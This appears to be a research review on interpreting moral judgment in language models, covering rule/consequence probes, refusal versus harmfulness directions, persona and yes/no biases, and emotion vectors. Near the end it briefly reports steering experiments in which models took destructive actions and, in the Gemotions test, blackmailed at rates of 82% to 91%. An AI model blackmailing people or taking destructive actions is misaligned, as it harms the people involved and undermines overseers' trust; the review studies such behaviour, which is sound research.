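In *Rule vs. Consequence*, published in October 2026, Eugenie Shi looked inside models for the difference between judging by a rule and judging by results. Some questions appealed to a rule, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and others asked the model to consider the effects on those involved. For each kind of question, the correct answer according to existing moral benchmarks was "acceptable" in half of the main examples and "unacceptable" in the other half. The dataset has 1,452 examples, including 720 for training and 32 that Shi wrote by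 hand in new wording.

Shi trained simple classifiers on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One direction tracked whether the question was about a rule or consequences, with correlations between 0.875 and 0.978, and was almost unrelated to the correct answer. A second direction tracked the correct answer, with correlations between 0.856 and 0.909. The absolute correlation between examples' positions along the two directions was below 0.04 in every model. If models had a single internal scale from strict to lenient, the two directions should have overlapped much more.

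Shi then steered Qwen along the rule/consequence direction. On rule-based questions, steering toward consequences raised the log odds of "acceptable" by 2.0 when that was the correct answer and by 2.9 when it wasn't. A rise of 2.0 multiplies the odds by about seven. On consequence-based questions, steering toward rules lowered the log odds by 0.6 and 1.4, respectively. At a somewhat lower strength, steering along this direction shifted the log odds by 1.7 on average, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random directions.

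However, it isn't clear which way the effect goes. In a separate set of results for the same layer and strength, the log odds for rule-based questions with acceptable answers fall by 1.1 instead of rising by 2.0, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the verdicts, so the model doesn't seem to depend on them alone.

The rule/consequence direction may also largely reflect wording. On the 32 newly worded items, the classifier correctly identified the kind of question 19 times (0.594), while a keyword search was right 24 times (0.750) and random guessing would be right about 16 times. On neutral prompts, the direction had no detectable relationship with the kind of reasoning the model used. It is therefore better evidence that models encode how a question is asked than that they have a rule-based way of judging.

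Ten of the new scenarios came with a rule-based question and a consequence-based question whose correct answers conflict. In one, a doctor has a single dose of medicine for two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who joined the waiting list first. Steering raised the model's score on the ten rule-based questions from four to seven and left its score on the consequence-based questions at eight. Shi takes this as a sign that the direction affects the two kinds of question differently, but the result is based on three changed answers.

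The larger limitation is that the study used mostly everyday moral cases, such as throwing away rotting fruit, and no trolley cases. Shi varied the question but not whether a death was a means or a side effect, so the study doesn't show whether a model uses causal structure to decide against pushing the man.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* offers a hint that models represent a conflict separately from its resolution. Its directions for moral dilemmas overlapped with the directions for the values in conflict, such as care and loyalty, 2.7 times as much as mismatched pairs did. Most of what the dilemma directions represented was specific to the particular conflict. We would expect this at an early stage of processing if the structure view is right, but the study didn't test whether the model then uses the representation.

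### Telling structure from alarm

The structure view predicts that editing a model's representation of causal role or intention will change its verdict. For example, if an experimenter makes the model represent the man's death as a side effect, its objection to pushing him in the footbridge case should weaken. Greene's view could predict the same result, since the edit might remove whatever sets off the alarm. If the experimenter also holds the emotion signal at its original level, the structure view still predicts a weaker objection, but Greene's view does not.

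| Edit to a model that objects to pushing the man | If an alarm drives the verdict | If structure drives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the death as a side effect | Objection weakens | Objection weakens |
| The same edit, with the emotion signal held at its original level | Objection stays | Objection weakens |
| Remove only the emotion signal | Objection weakens | Objection stays |

Adding an emotion signal is a less decisive test because it shows only whether the signal is enough to change a verdict. If structure and alarm both contribute, the edits should have partial effects.

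The structure signal must also represent the structure of the case rather than the objects in the story. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, some of the neurons that responded most strongly to trolley prompts had descriptions matching the story's machinery, such as levers. A direction computed by comparing the footbridge and switch cases could therefore represent bridges and levers instead of whether the harm is a means or a side effect. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to find the direction in one set of stories and test it in others with different settings.

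The structure view and the alarm view can both explain why the number of lives would make little difference to the footbridge verdict, since a rule that forbids using people as a means, whatever the benefit, would have the same effect as an alarm. Removing the emotion signal should help distinguish the two views. The number of lives should start to matter if an alarm drives the verdict, but should still make little difference if a rule does, because the rule should remain in place.

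The view's last prediction is that, if emotion follows judgment, an experimenter should be able to read the verdict from an earlier layer than any emotion signal that distinguishes the push from a matched case. A general response to the word "killed" wouldn't count, because it would appear in both cases. The timing may be hard to measure, though. In Mistral and Llama, Shi could read both the kind of question and the correct answer from virtually every layer, so a classifier might detect a likely verdict long before the model reaches one. Qwen's own answers matched the benchmark only 61% of the time, although a classifier could read the correct answer perfectly from its activity. An experimenter testing the timing therefore has to look for the answer the model will actually give.

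## The view that refusals, personas and wording produce the apparent objection

A model that answers "no" when asked about pushing the man may be declining to take part, playing a more anxious character than usual, or favouring the word "no", rather than judging the push. Sceptics about models' moral verdicts suspect that such causes explain much of the apparent objection. If they are right, an edit could change the answer without affecting either an alarm-like signal or a rule.

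*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* found few clear objections when it posed 31 trolley dilemmas to the model, each with five lives on one side and one on the other. Fifteen varied the method of intervening, from a lever to a bribe, and sixteen varied who the people were. Only one answer recommended against intervening. Eleven made no definite recommendation, including the one to the plain lever case, and several of these attributed the argument for saving five to "most people" before adding that the decision depended on one's values.

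The model's only objection was to killing one homeless person to save five wealthy people. When the prompt swapped "homeless" and "wealthy", the model recommended intervening. The audit kept only one answer per prompt, so the difference might be due to chance. It also coded only switch-like cases, where most people accept the sacrifice too, so it doesn't show how often the model objects to pushing someone.

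### Refusing and judging

Companies train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and a story about killing someone might trigger a refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's recognition of harm is internally distinct from its tendency to refuse. They recorded the model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

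At the end of the request, the model's activity mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, and harmful requests that the model went on to accept still resembled other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, its activity mostly reflected whether it was about to refuse, so the accepted harmful requests resembled harmless ones. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the directions computed for harmfulness and refusal was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *HARC* (2026) also reports that models encode the two as separable directions.

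Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so a refusal alone can't show which signal an edit has changed. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a reply inversion task, in which the model reports harm by agreeing. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The unedited model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction didn't change it.

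In their example of a dangerous request, the user wanted to make a bomb. The model correctly answered "Certainly", meaning that the request was harmful, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", meaning that it was harmless. The edit seems to have pushed the model towards a word that often appears in refusals, whatever the word meant in context. It didn't make the model judge the request more harmful or decline to answer.

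In the footbridge dilemma, too, a refusal signal could easily make a model answer "no" when asked whether pushing the man is acceptable, even if it has no moral objection. Also asking "Is it wrong to push the man?" would expose this, because a model that objects would have to answer "yes".

Asking both questions also gives an estimate of each effect. For example, an edit might raise the verdict score by 2.0 points on "Is it acceptable?" and by 0.4 on "Is it wrong?", where a higher score means more opposed on both questions. If the effects are additive, the edit has strengthened the objection by the average of the two, 1.2 points, and the tendency to answer "no" by half the difference, 0.8 points. An edit that affected only the tendency to answer "no" would raise one score and lower the other by the same amount.

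Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction distinguishes requests that could cause harm from requests that couldn't. Someone asking about the footbridge isn't asking for help to hurt anyone, so the direction may not be the alarm in Greene's theory. Before treating it as that alarm, an experimenter would have to check that it responds differently to matched versions of the dilemma.

A refusal is directed at the model's own reply, while Greene's alarm is directed at the act in the story. A refusal is still arguably a sort of alarm, because it responds to certain content and stops the model from answering, whatever the benefits of an answer would be. But a model that refuses to discuss the footbridge hasn't given a verdict for the refusal to explain, and it might still judge, when pressed, that pushing is right.

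### Counting refusals separately

An experiment should therefore record at least four outcomes: accepting the sacrifice, objecting to it, discussing it without a clear choice, and refusing to answer. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* recorded a refusal to choose only if the model maintained it after a clarification, because several models declined at first but later made a choice. This rule is sensible if the edited and unedited models get the same clarification.

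Leaving refusals out can make an edit appear to increase objections when it doesn't. Suppose an unedited model accepts the sacrifice in 50 of 100 runs, objects in 40 and refuses to answer in 10. After an edit, it accepts in 20, objects in 40 and refuses in 40. The model objects as often as before, but because refusals have replaced 30 acceptances, objections rise from 44% to 67% of the runs with a verdict.

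Free-text answers make the outcomes easier to distinguish. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) had models state their decisions on moral dilemmas in their own words. Other models then classified the answers, with refusals recorded separately. Judges from two model families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 answers, and in those they always agreed on which side the model had taken. Llama 3.1-8B was far less decisive in the trolley audit, perhaps because it is a small, older model, or because the two studies used different prompts and rules for coding the answers.

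### A change of character

A language model learns from the writing of many kinds of people, and later training makes it behave by default as a helpful assistant. An edit meant to add alarm could instead make it respond more like a frightened bystander or a stern preacher. It might well then object to pushing the man, but it would also answer many other questions differently.

Playing a character changes models' moral answers. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-question moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters. On a scale from 0 to 5, the standard deviation of a typical question's average rating across characters was 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. When the same character answered the same question repeatedly, the standard deviation averaged only about 0.01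 in the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.3 in the least consistent ones, so the choice of character mattered far more than random variation. However, the questionnaire covers broad values such as loyalty and purity, so these figures don't show how much a character would change a footbridge verdict.

The direction of the change also depends on the model, so no single correction would work for all of them. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), giving GPT-4o any of the characters made it blame the narrator of a dilemma more than it did by default, while LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3 blamed the narrator less.

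Researchers can produce similar changes by editing a model's internal activity. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that steering a model along an altruism direction changed both how it talked and how it split sums of up to $100 with another player. At high steering strengths, the model's reasoning sometimes disagreed with its final choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

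Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure this kind of shift. They had three models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's activity over the answers that fitted each role. In all three models, the main difference among the roles ran from fantastical characters at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other, close to the default assistant. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Steering models away from the assistant's end made them more willing to take on other identities, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

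An alarm edit could plausibly move a model away from its assistant character. Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users tended to do this. In Gemma 2 27B, "calm" was among the traits closest to the default assistant, so adding something like panic might make the model less calm and therefore less like the assistant.

An experimenter can start by measuring the model's position along the axis before and after the edit. A large shift would be a warning that the model's character had changed, but a small one wouldn't rule that out, because the roles differ along several directions. Depending on the model, Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions to capture 70% of the variation among roles. They also averaged activity over whole answers, so the measurement may work less well on a one-word verdict.

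The next control is a persona edit of equal size. Lu and colleagues scaled their steering to the typical size of the residual stream, which makes edits along different directions easier to compare. If steering the model towards a nervous character changes the footbridge verdict as much as the alarm edit does, the experiment hasn't shown that alarm is responsible for the change. This is a stricter control than a random direction of the same size. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) points out that a random direction can't rule out that the edit works through a neighbouring behaviour.

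A more direct test would apply the alarm edit while holding the model's position along the persona directions at its original value. Lu and colleagues similarly kept activity along the Assistant Axis within its normal range, which reduced harmful or bizarre replies without making the models less capable. If this removes most of the alarm edit's effect, the persona shift probably explains it. If the effect remains, a persona shift along those directions can't be the main cause.

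Unrelated questions can help show whether the edit changed only an alarm that responds to the push or gave the model a new character. If it changed only the alarm, the model should give the same answers about arithmetic, holiday plans and who it is, and should judge harmless moral cases, such as returning a lost wallet, much as before. A new character might change many of these answers.

The experimenter should also vary whether the model is the agent or an observer. In *ABHBench* (2026), models decided what to do as an android in situations where one option was to shoot. Their decisions changed when they were asked which option they preferred as outside observers, so testing one perspective can't replace testing the other. In *CLASH* (2025), models performed significantly worse on high-stakes dilemmas when the prompt used the first person.

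*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses dilemmas about whether to report someone, and it separates three easily confused questions: whether reporting is right, whether people do it, and whether the model itself would. An edited model might reply that it wouldn't push the man while still judging the push to be right. Such a reply would be evidence of how the character it is playing would act, but only weak evidence of its moral verdict.

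An alarm might have a larger effect when the dilemma is written in the first person. If Cushman is right that people have an aversion to performing certain acts, imagining oneself pushing should arouse it more than reading about a stranger doing so. A difference between the first-person and third-person versions therefore isn't enough to reject the alarm view. The persona measurements and unrelated questions are also needed to check whether the rest of the model's behaviour changed.

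### "No", inaction and the order of the options

Even a model that answers in its usual character may not answer for moral reasons. A yes/no question ties the model's verdict to a particular word and to that word's position among the options. Huang separated the three by asking about the same dilemmas in many ways: whether the model approved or opposed, with "yes" or "no" listed first, and with neutral labels such as A and B. The study collected about 1.35 million answers from ten models on 20 dilemmas.

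Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion vectors, had the largest apparent bias when it answered without extended reasoning. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, its bias towards "no" was 0.91 when "yes" came first. The word "no" itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its position as the last option for 0.21. Huang could interpret fewer of this model's answers than planned, so the exact numbers are uncertain. With extended reasoning, the bias shrank by 0.70.

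With its reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6-Luna showed almost no bias on yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it tended to agree too readily both that it approved and that it opposed. The strength of this tendency was 0.42, and a standard yes/no check would have missed it.

These pulls affect a model's answer most when it is close to undecided, which matters for steering. Huang describes a model's stance on a dilemma as a number, θ, from −1 (against the sacrifice) to 1 (for it). The log odds that its answer favours the sacrifice are (θ + m)/s when "yes" supports the sacrifice and (θ − m)/s when "no" does. Here m is the pull towards "yes" (negative if the pull is towards "no"), and a small s means the model switches sharply from one answer to the other.

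An invented model has m = −0.4 and s = 0.2. An edit lowers its θ from 0.8 to 0.2, making it less confident about the sacrifice, though it still leans in favour.

| Question | Answers favouring the sacrifice before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve of the sacrifice?" | 88% | 27% |
| "Do you oppose the sacrifice?" | over 99% | 95% |

Asking only the first question would suggest that the edit had reversed the verdict, so an edit that only made a model less confident could be mistaken for one that added an alarm. Averaging the log odds from both questions removes the pull and gives 4 before the edit and 1 after it, which correctly shows weaker support.

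A preference for doing nothing causes a related problem. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas so that inaction led to opposite results. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put it down only if the driver agrees, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver intervenes. To have the deer put down in both versions, a model must answer "yes" to having the friend proceed and "no" to stopping them. Answering "no" to both means choosing inaction whatever happens to the deer, which the study counts as omission bias.

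Across eight models, the rate of omission bias ranged from 6.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% in Gemma 3 12B. It was 49% in Llama 3.1-8B, which nevertheless recommended intervening in most of the trolley prompts in the audit. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed, which raised the average rate to about 30%, compared with about 17% for a random sample from the full set. A low rate doesn't guarantee consistency, since Gemini answered "yes" to both versions in 22.7% of cases.

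The study also can't fully separate a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. A model with Sonnet 4.5's tendency to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction even if it didn't. Four questions about the footbridge case would separate the two.

| Situation and question | Answer if the model objects | What objecting favours |
|---|---|---|
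| You could push the man. Should you push him? | No | Inaction |
| You could push the man. Should you leave him where he is? | Yes | Inaction |
| A stranger is about to push the man. Should you let it happen? | No | Intervening |
| A stranger is about to push the man. Should you stop it? | Yes | Intervening |

A model with a settled objection would give the answers in the middle column. A model that favours "no" would appear to object in the first and third rows, while one that favours inaction would appear to object in the first two. The questions about the stranger aren't quite equivalent to the others, because someone might consistently think that pushing is wrong but that they have no duty to prevent it. Comparing how an edit changes the answers is therefore better than expecting all four to match from the start.

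Each question should also appear with the options in both orders. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, swapping the order of two actions had little effect on GPT-4o and a larger one on LLaMA-4-Maverick. Huang found that some models favoured the first option with one set of labels and the last with another, so a correction based on "yes" and "no" may not work for "A" and "B".

### Paraphrases and matched vocabulary

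Experimenters should word every version of a dilemma in several ways, without changing the moral facts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a useful template for third-person paraphrases. It instructs a model to describe events neutrally, keep the activities, settings and relationships the same, and stay close to the original length. The study also produced versions in which the narrator expresses guilt, but these would be unsuitable as neutral paraphrases because the guilt could raise an emotion signal by itself.

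*Moral Preferences of LLMs Under Directed Contextual Influence* tested models on trolley-style choices about whom to save, adding small cues to the context. The cues came in pairs that differed only in which group they favoured. They often shifted the choices significantly, even when they were only superficially relevant. Some models that seemed neutral without a cue moved more readily in one direction than the other. A model with a balanced starting verdict therefore may not respond equally to edits for and against the sacrifice.

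Paraphrases don't help if the two cases being compared use different vocabulary throughout, as the footbridge and switch stories do. The pole and trap-door versions of the footbridge avoid this if both mention the same objects:

- Dana uses a pole to push the man off the bridge, past a switch that opens a trap door.
- Dana uses a pole to push a switch that opens a trap door, and the man falls off the bridge.

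Both versions contain a push, a pole, a switch, a trap door and a falling man, and in both his body stops the trolley. Someone applies personal force to him only in the first. If an alarm signal is higher in the first version across many pairs like this, with different people, tools and settings, vocabulary is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Concern for outcomes and aversion to harm

Careful wording can show that a model really objects, but not whether an edit has made it more averse to harm or less concerned about saving lives. In 2013, the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski adapted a method called process dissociation to separate these two causes in people. *To kill or not to kill*, a review of moral decision measures, explains that they argued a person can endorse one inclination without rejecting the other, and that they used 20 dilemmas to estimate each separately.

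The dilemmas come in pairs, such as the two versions of the crying baby case in *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*. In the usual version, smothering the baby stops soldiers from killing the townspeople, so concern for outcomes favours the act and aversion to harm opposes it. In the matched version, smothering the baby only saves the townspeople from forced labour, so both oppose the act.

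The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm leads to rejection with probability D, and otherwise the person accepts the act. The chances of rejecting the harm are then:

- when it brings no net benefit: U + (1 − U)D
- when it does bring a net benefit: (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

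For example, a model might reject 90% of harms without a net benefit and 60% of harms with one, so U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and D = 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. If an edit lowers those rates to 65% and 35%, U stays at 0.30 but D falls to 0.35/0.70 = 0.50. On this analysis, the edit has reduced the model's aversion to harm without changing its concern for outcomes, which is the expected effect of removing an alarm. For comparison, *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (2025) reported averages of 0.19 for U and 0.47 for D in human participants.

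*More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction* found a similar pattern in people. Participants with the addiction had a significantly lower D than the comparison group. Their U was somewhat higher, but not significantly so, and the study was fairly small, so it can't rule out a real difference in U as well. A model can answer thousands of questions before and after an edit, which should make it much easier to tell whether U has stayed the same.

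*Social class and moral judgment* suggests describing U as a tendency to maximise outcomes and D as a tendency to reject harm. These neutral labels are safer because either an alarm or a rule against killing could raise D.

The equations also fit poorly with Greene's view. In them, aversion to harm decides only when concern for outcomes hasn't already settled the matter, whereas an alarm is supposed to override that concern. If the alarm acts first, the chance of rejecting a beneficial harm is D, and the chance of rejecting a harm without a benefit is D + (1 − D)U. The invented results then give D = 0.60 and U = 0.75 before the edit, and D = 0.35 and U = 0.46 after it, so the same answers now suggest that the edit reduced both tendencies.

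Varying the number of lives saved would help decide between the two versions. Saving 50 people instead of five would presumably raise U, which under the standard equations would make the model reject the beneficial harm less often. If an alarm acts first, the rejection rate should hardly change. Either way, researchers should report the raw rejection rates alongside U and D.

A general preference for inaction can inflate D too, because rejecting the harm always means doing nothing. Gawronski and colleagues later addressed this with the CNI model, which estimates that preference (I) separately from sensitivity to consequences (C) and sensitivity to moral norms (N). Process dissociation uses only dilemmas in which a norm forbids the act, as *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* explains. The CNI model adds dilemmas in which a norm, such as a duty to rescue someone, requires action, and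 again varies whether acting does more good than harm.

In the CNI model, consequences determine the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms determine it with probability N, and if neither does, the person stays inactive with probability I. When a norm forbids the act, the standard D therefore corresponds to N + (1 − N)I. A D of 0.86 could come from a strong response to norms (N = 0.86, I = 0) or from a weak response to norms combined with a strong preference for inaction (N = 0.29, I = 0.80).

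The rescue cases distinguish these two models. When a norm requires action and acting would also do more good than harm, the probability of choosing inaction is (1 − C)(1 − N)I. With C = 0.30, the first model would never choose inaction, while the second would do so about 40% of the time. These cases would therefore help explain the edit that lowered D from 0.86 to 0.50, which could have weakened the response to norms or lowered the second model's preference for inaction from 0.80 to about 0.30. If the questions always use "no" for inaction, a weaker tendency to answer "no" would look the same as a weaker preference for inaction, so the rescue cases need both wordings as well.

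## Whether a vector represents alarm or something broader

If adding a "fear" vector to a model's activations makes it start objecting to the sacrifice, an experimenter can attribute the objection to fear only if the edit changed fear and nothing else that affects the verdict. The vector might also represent general unpleasantness, the information that someone is in danger, or a sense that the question is a serious moral one.

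### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues' list of 171 emotion words includes "alarmed", "horrified" and "disgusted" as well as milder ones such as "nostalgic". The team chose 100 mostly everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each topic for each emotion, or 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so that a vector couldn't simply detect a word such as "afraid". Claude had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Using the same topics for every emotion also kept the vectors from simply reflecting differences in topic.

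The team averaged the model's activity over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions, which removes what the emotions have in common, such as the style of a short story. Finally, they took the main directions in which the model's activity varied on emotionless dialogues, enough to account for half of the variance, and removed them from the resulting vectors.

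Subtracting the average does not remove what only the unpleasant emotions share. In the invented example below, a model represents four emotions with four numbers.

| | Emotional content | Unpleasantness | Specific to fear | Specific to sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sadness | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Joy | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
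| Fear minus average | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sadness minus average | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The subtraction removes general emotional content, but unpleasantness is still the largest part of both vectors. Adding this "fear" vector would increase unpleasantness twice as much as anything specific to fear. The real vectors seem to have a similar problem, since they differ mainly in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), which accounts for about 27% of their variance.

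None of the topics requires a character to decide whether someone lives or dies. This is useful because the vectors can't have picked up the content of trolley dilemmas from the stories. But what Greene means by an alarm is closer to recoiling from something you are about to do, which may have little in common with alarm that someone has towed your car.

### Checks on what the vectors respond to

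Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that the stories conveyed the intended emotion. They then looked at which passages in a large collection of other documents activated each vector most, and which words each vector made more likely. The "afraid" vector, for instance, raised the probability of "panic" and "terror".

In a better check, the team changed only the amount of Tylenol a user reported taking for back pain, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. In a related prompt, the user felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asked for help getting more. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. The two versions differed by one digit and the user was cheerful in both, so the vector must respond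 to more than frightening words.

This still doesn't show whether the vector represents fear or danger. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that such vectors may reflect the type of situation a model is dealing with, because people describe situations in emotional language. Some evidence comes from Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding either negative emotions, such as paranoia, or a "perfectionist" personality trait made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. Perfectionism isn't an emotion, so Peiris suggests that both edits put the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

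Peiris proposes testing this by comparing emotion vectors with features that a separate network extracts from the model's activity without emotion labels. If those features are active during a behaviour while the emotion vectors are flat, something outside the emotion vectors is probably responsible. The same comparison would work for the footbridge dilemma, where a feature for irreversible danger might predict the verdict better than any emotion vector. Greene describes the alarm largely by what it does, so such a feature could still be alarm-like if it vetoed the push, but calling it fear would be misleading.

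### Emotion vectors in models that outsiders can edit

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, so outside researchers can't repeat these edits on it. They need similar vectors in a model they can download. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same procedure with the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones. Hollowell checked 300 of them by hand, and all but two clearly conveyed the right emotion.

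The vectors were arranged much like Claude's. They again differed mainly in valence, which accounted for 26.7% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. Arousal, or how intense an emotion is, correlated with human ratings at 0.67, close to Claude's 0.66. But it appeared as a separate axis only when Hollowell used all 171 emotions, and only in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

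This is a problem here because arousal is a large part of what distinguishes alarm from sadness. Other results are also discouraging. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), correlations with human arousal ratings in two smaller models rose from at most 0.21 to at least 0.43 when a different model had written the stories. *Gemotions*, a replication on the newer Gemma 4 31B, found that the second main axis separated stubborn and vindictive from serene and peaceful, which doesn't correspond neatly to arousal. Its steering test, with 100 trials per condition, produced blackmail rates between 82% and 91%, a range small enough to be due to chance.

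The vectors also don't distinguish well between kinds of fear. In Gemma 2, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Hollowell listed the 20 strongest activations for each of sixteen fear-related vectors, 320 in all, and found only 72 distinct ones. At these extremes, the sixteen vectors behaved like "a single racing-heart detector". The story prompt might be partly responsible, because it told Claude to convey emotions through physical sensations. The usual footbridge story doesn't mention anyone's heartbeat, so a vector of this kind could miss alarm about the act itself.

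Some activations had little to do with emotion. The passages that most activated the "desperate" and "surprised" vectors included words such as "don't" and "couldn't", and both responded strongly to a patent for a combustion engine. A vector that responds to "don't" could easily look like an alarm signal in a prompt that asks whether to push someone. Still, every vector was at least one standard deviation more active on the stories for its emotion than on ordinary text, so averages over whole passages should be more reliable than single peaks.

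Hollowell has released the Gemma vectors but didn't test whether adding or removing them changes the model's behavior. Gemma 2 27B would be convenient for a trolley experiment because Lu and colleagues have already mapped the characters it can play. But testing a chatbot's verdicts would require the version trained as an assistant, and Hollowell leaves open how much that training changes the emotion directions.

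### Whose emotion the vector tracks

If the "afraid" vector is active while a model reads about the push, it could reflect the terror the man presumably feels, the horror the bystander may feel at what they are about to do, or a worried reply the model may be preparing. The alarm in Greene's theory is a reaction in whoever is judging or choosing the act, so it doesn't include the man's terror.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors track the emotion most relevant to the current words and the words likely to come next, so the vectors can switch from one person's emotion to another's within a sentence. They used 16 test passages in which two people had different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, with a word such as "her", that person's emotion became active again in the later layers while the other person's stayed low.

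They also looked for a signal that would track one character's emotion throughout a conversation. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hid their feelings or talked about something else. It identified the correct emotion from fifteen options with 39% to 83% accuracy, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, so the team suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

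Part 2 of their paper draws a more useful distinction, between the current speaker's emotion and the other party's. The team generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, varied the two parties' emotions independently, and computed separate vectors for each party's emotion during each party's turn. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the speaker was the person or the assistant, and so were the vectors for the other party's emotion. But the current-speaker vectors were almost at right angles to the other-party vectors. The same pattern appeared when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". The model therefore seems to represent the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's, without reserving a special set of emotions for the assistant.

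The original story vectors are closer to the current speaker's emotion, which is mildly encouraging for using them to represent the reaction of whoever is answering. However, a trolley story isn't a dialogue, and nobody has shown that models represent the bystander and the man the way they represent the current speaker and the other speaker in a dialogue.

An experimenter looking for the model's own reaction should also measure the emotion vectors' activity just before the assistant's reply. Activity there correlated with activity during the reply at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. But the signal just before the reply may reflect the tone of a reply the model is already preparing, in which case it could result from the verdict instead of causing it.

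Changing the story would be a more direct test. The man could see the bystander coming and be terrified in one version, and have his back turned and never notice in another. An alarm about the push should be present in both, while a signal that tracks the man's fear should drop when he is unaware. If the pole and trap-door versions also use the unaware man, a difference between them is less likely to come from what he feels.

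The five workers are also in danger, so adding an "afraid" vector throughout the prompt might make saving them seem more urgent and the model more willing to push. Steering only on the words that describe the push would reduce this risk.

Harm vectors raise the same question. *The Pain Axis* (2026) studies a direction for harm directed at the model itself. Adding it to neutral prompts produced a similar progression of pain-like language in 25 models. Using that direction to represent harm to the man could test something quite different.

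### Edits that change more than one thing

Philosophers of causation call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes both its target variable and another variable that affects the outcome. The comedy sketch that Valdesolo and DeSteno used may have been fat-handed, because it could have made people less serious as well as happier.

Steering a model towards one emotion often seems to change others too. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had people rate the emotions in text from a steered model. Steering towards anger also made the text seem more disgusted, sad and fearful, and steering towards fear made it seem sadder. An automatic emotion classifier mostly missed this, giving stable or falling ratings for the untargeted emotions. A classifier alone therefore isn't enough to show that an edit changes only the targeted emotion.

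In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), adding a vector for anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness made a Llama model refuse more often. Joy and excitement had the same effect as fear, which suggests that the cause is broader than fear. If someone had tested only fear, the result would have looked like evidence that fear causes refusal.

Controlling for the size of an edit doesn't solve this problem. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. A classifier using only a tweet's position along those directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 88.7% accuracy in one model and 90.7% in the other. Removing the directions lowered the models' own accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions did, after the team matched the size of the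 changes. But they conclude that they haven't established a uniquely emotional mechanism, because the emotion directions may share information about sentiment with other directions.

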